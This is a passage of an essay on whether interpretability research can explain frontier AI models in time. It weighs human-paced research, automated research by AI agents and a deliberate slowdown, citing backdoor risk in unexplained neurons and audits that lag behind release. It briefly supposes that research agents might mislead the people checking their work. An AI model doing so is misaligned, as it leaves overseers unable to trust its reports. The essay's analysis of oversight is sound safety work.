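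Frontier models also keep changing. If each year's model contained twice as much to explain as the last, researchers would have to double the amount they can explain every year just to keep the explained share constant. If they managed four doublings a year, the share would double only three times a year, and the wait would grow from 3.3 years to 4.4.

Exponential growth also makes the end look too easy. With yearly doubling, researchers would explain as much in the final year as in all previous years combined, which seems unlikely if they explain the easy mechanisms first. Suppose instead that the share explained doubles each period until it reaches half, and then the unexplained share halves each period. Getting to 50% takes 12.3 periods and getting from there to 99.99% takes another 12.3, for a total of about 25 years at the slow rate and 6 years at the fast one.

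ARC got stuck after explaining 5 of the 16 neurons in its 432-parameter network, which is one sign that the remainder is harder to explain. The remainder might also matter most for safety. Explaining 99.99% of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would still leave 46 unexplained. In one of the model's layers, 28 neurons do most of the addition, and a backdoor might need no more than that.

Even if researchers could extract every mechanism, some may make no sense to people. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes this worry in physics. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks other tools, possibly AI-based, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

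Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to teach people concepts that only a network had. She gave chess grandmasters puzzles built around ideas from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, without explaining them in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the reasons behind the system's moves. It is hard to judge how complete their understanding was, and they were among the world's best players, learning about a game with fixed rules. A safety team might have to learn unfamiliar concepts about software, people and the team's own tests, where there is no measure of skill comparable to a chess rating.

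### Three ways it could go

In *human-paced research*, people keep doing most of the thinking and use AI mainly as a tool. This path could close the gap in time only if dangerous AI arrived much later than the AI Futures Project expects and earlier explanations made later ones easier to produce. Amodei's estimate of 5–10 years was for reliable diagnosis and assumed the trajectory of early 2025. A complete account would presumably take longer. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved people towards problems likely to yield results sooner, which helps detection but leaves fewer people working on complete accounts.

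Readers could recognise this path by how much labour each result takes. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each circuit in a small sparse model. If papers in 2028 still report days of expert work per circuit, on models several years behind the frontier, then human labour is still limiting progress. Another sign would be audits that routinely finish after a model's release.

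On the path of *automated research*, agents do nearly all of the work and people check samples of it. This assumes that agents become as good at testing explanations as at proposing them, that the companies give them enough computing power, and that checking keeps up with the agents' work. It also assumes that the agents don't mislead their users, or that other software would detect it if they did. The gap could then close in a few years or less, at least for single outputs and well-defined abilities.

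A falling cost per explanation that passes an independent test would be a much better sign of success than the number of labels or papers, which agents can produce in bulk without understanding anything. An even better sign would be an agent that explained a previously unexplained ability in a model close to the frontier and correctly predicted failures on cases chosen by someone else. So far, agents have mostly reproduced published results or explained small circuits. The red-teaming system shows how fast this could change for any part of the problem that someone finds a way to score.

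The remaining path is a *deliberate slowdown* of AI development. It requires agreement among enough companies and governments, a way to catch those that cheat, and people who use the extra time for understanding. How much the extra time helps depends on how fast the research moves. Starting from 0.01%, the share would reach only 0.02% after a one-year delay if it doubled every year, but 0.16% if it doubled every three months.

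Support for slowing AI development has grown, but supporters disagree about how far to go. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He does want to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, and he proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Such limits would have to be written so that they don't also restrict the agents that do interpretability research, since that would slow interpretability along with AI development.

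Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explain why not. A proposal is weak evidence, and a law with enforceable limits would be much stronger. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the Hugging Face incident, but did so to strengthen security.

The clearest sign for interpretability would be a developer holding back a finished model until it passed a published test of its internals. Anthropic's practice in 2026 was some way short of this. Under the goal it retired in October, the official responsible for its safety policy could allow temporary internal use of a new model before the alignment audit was complete, and the company expected the official would usually do so.
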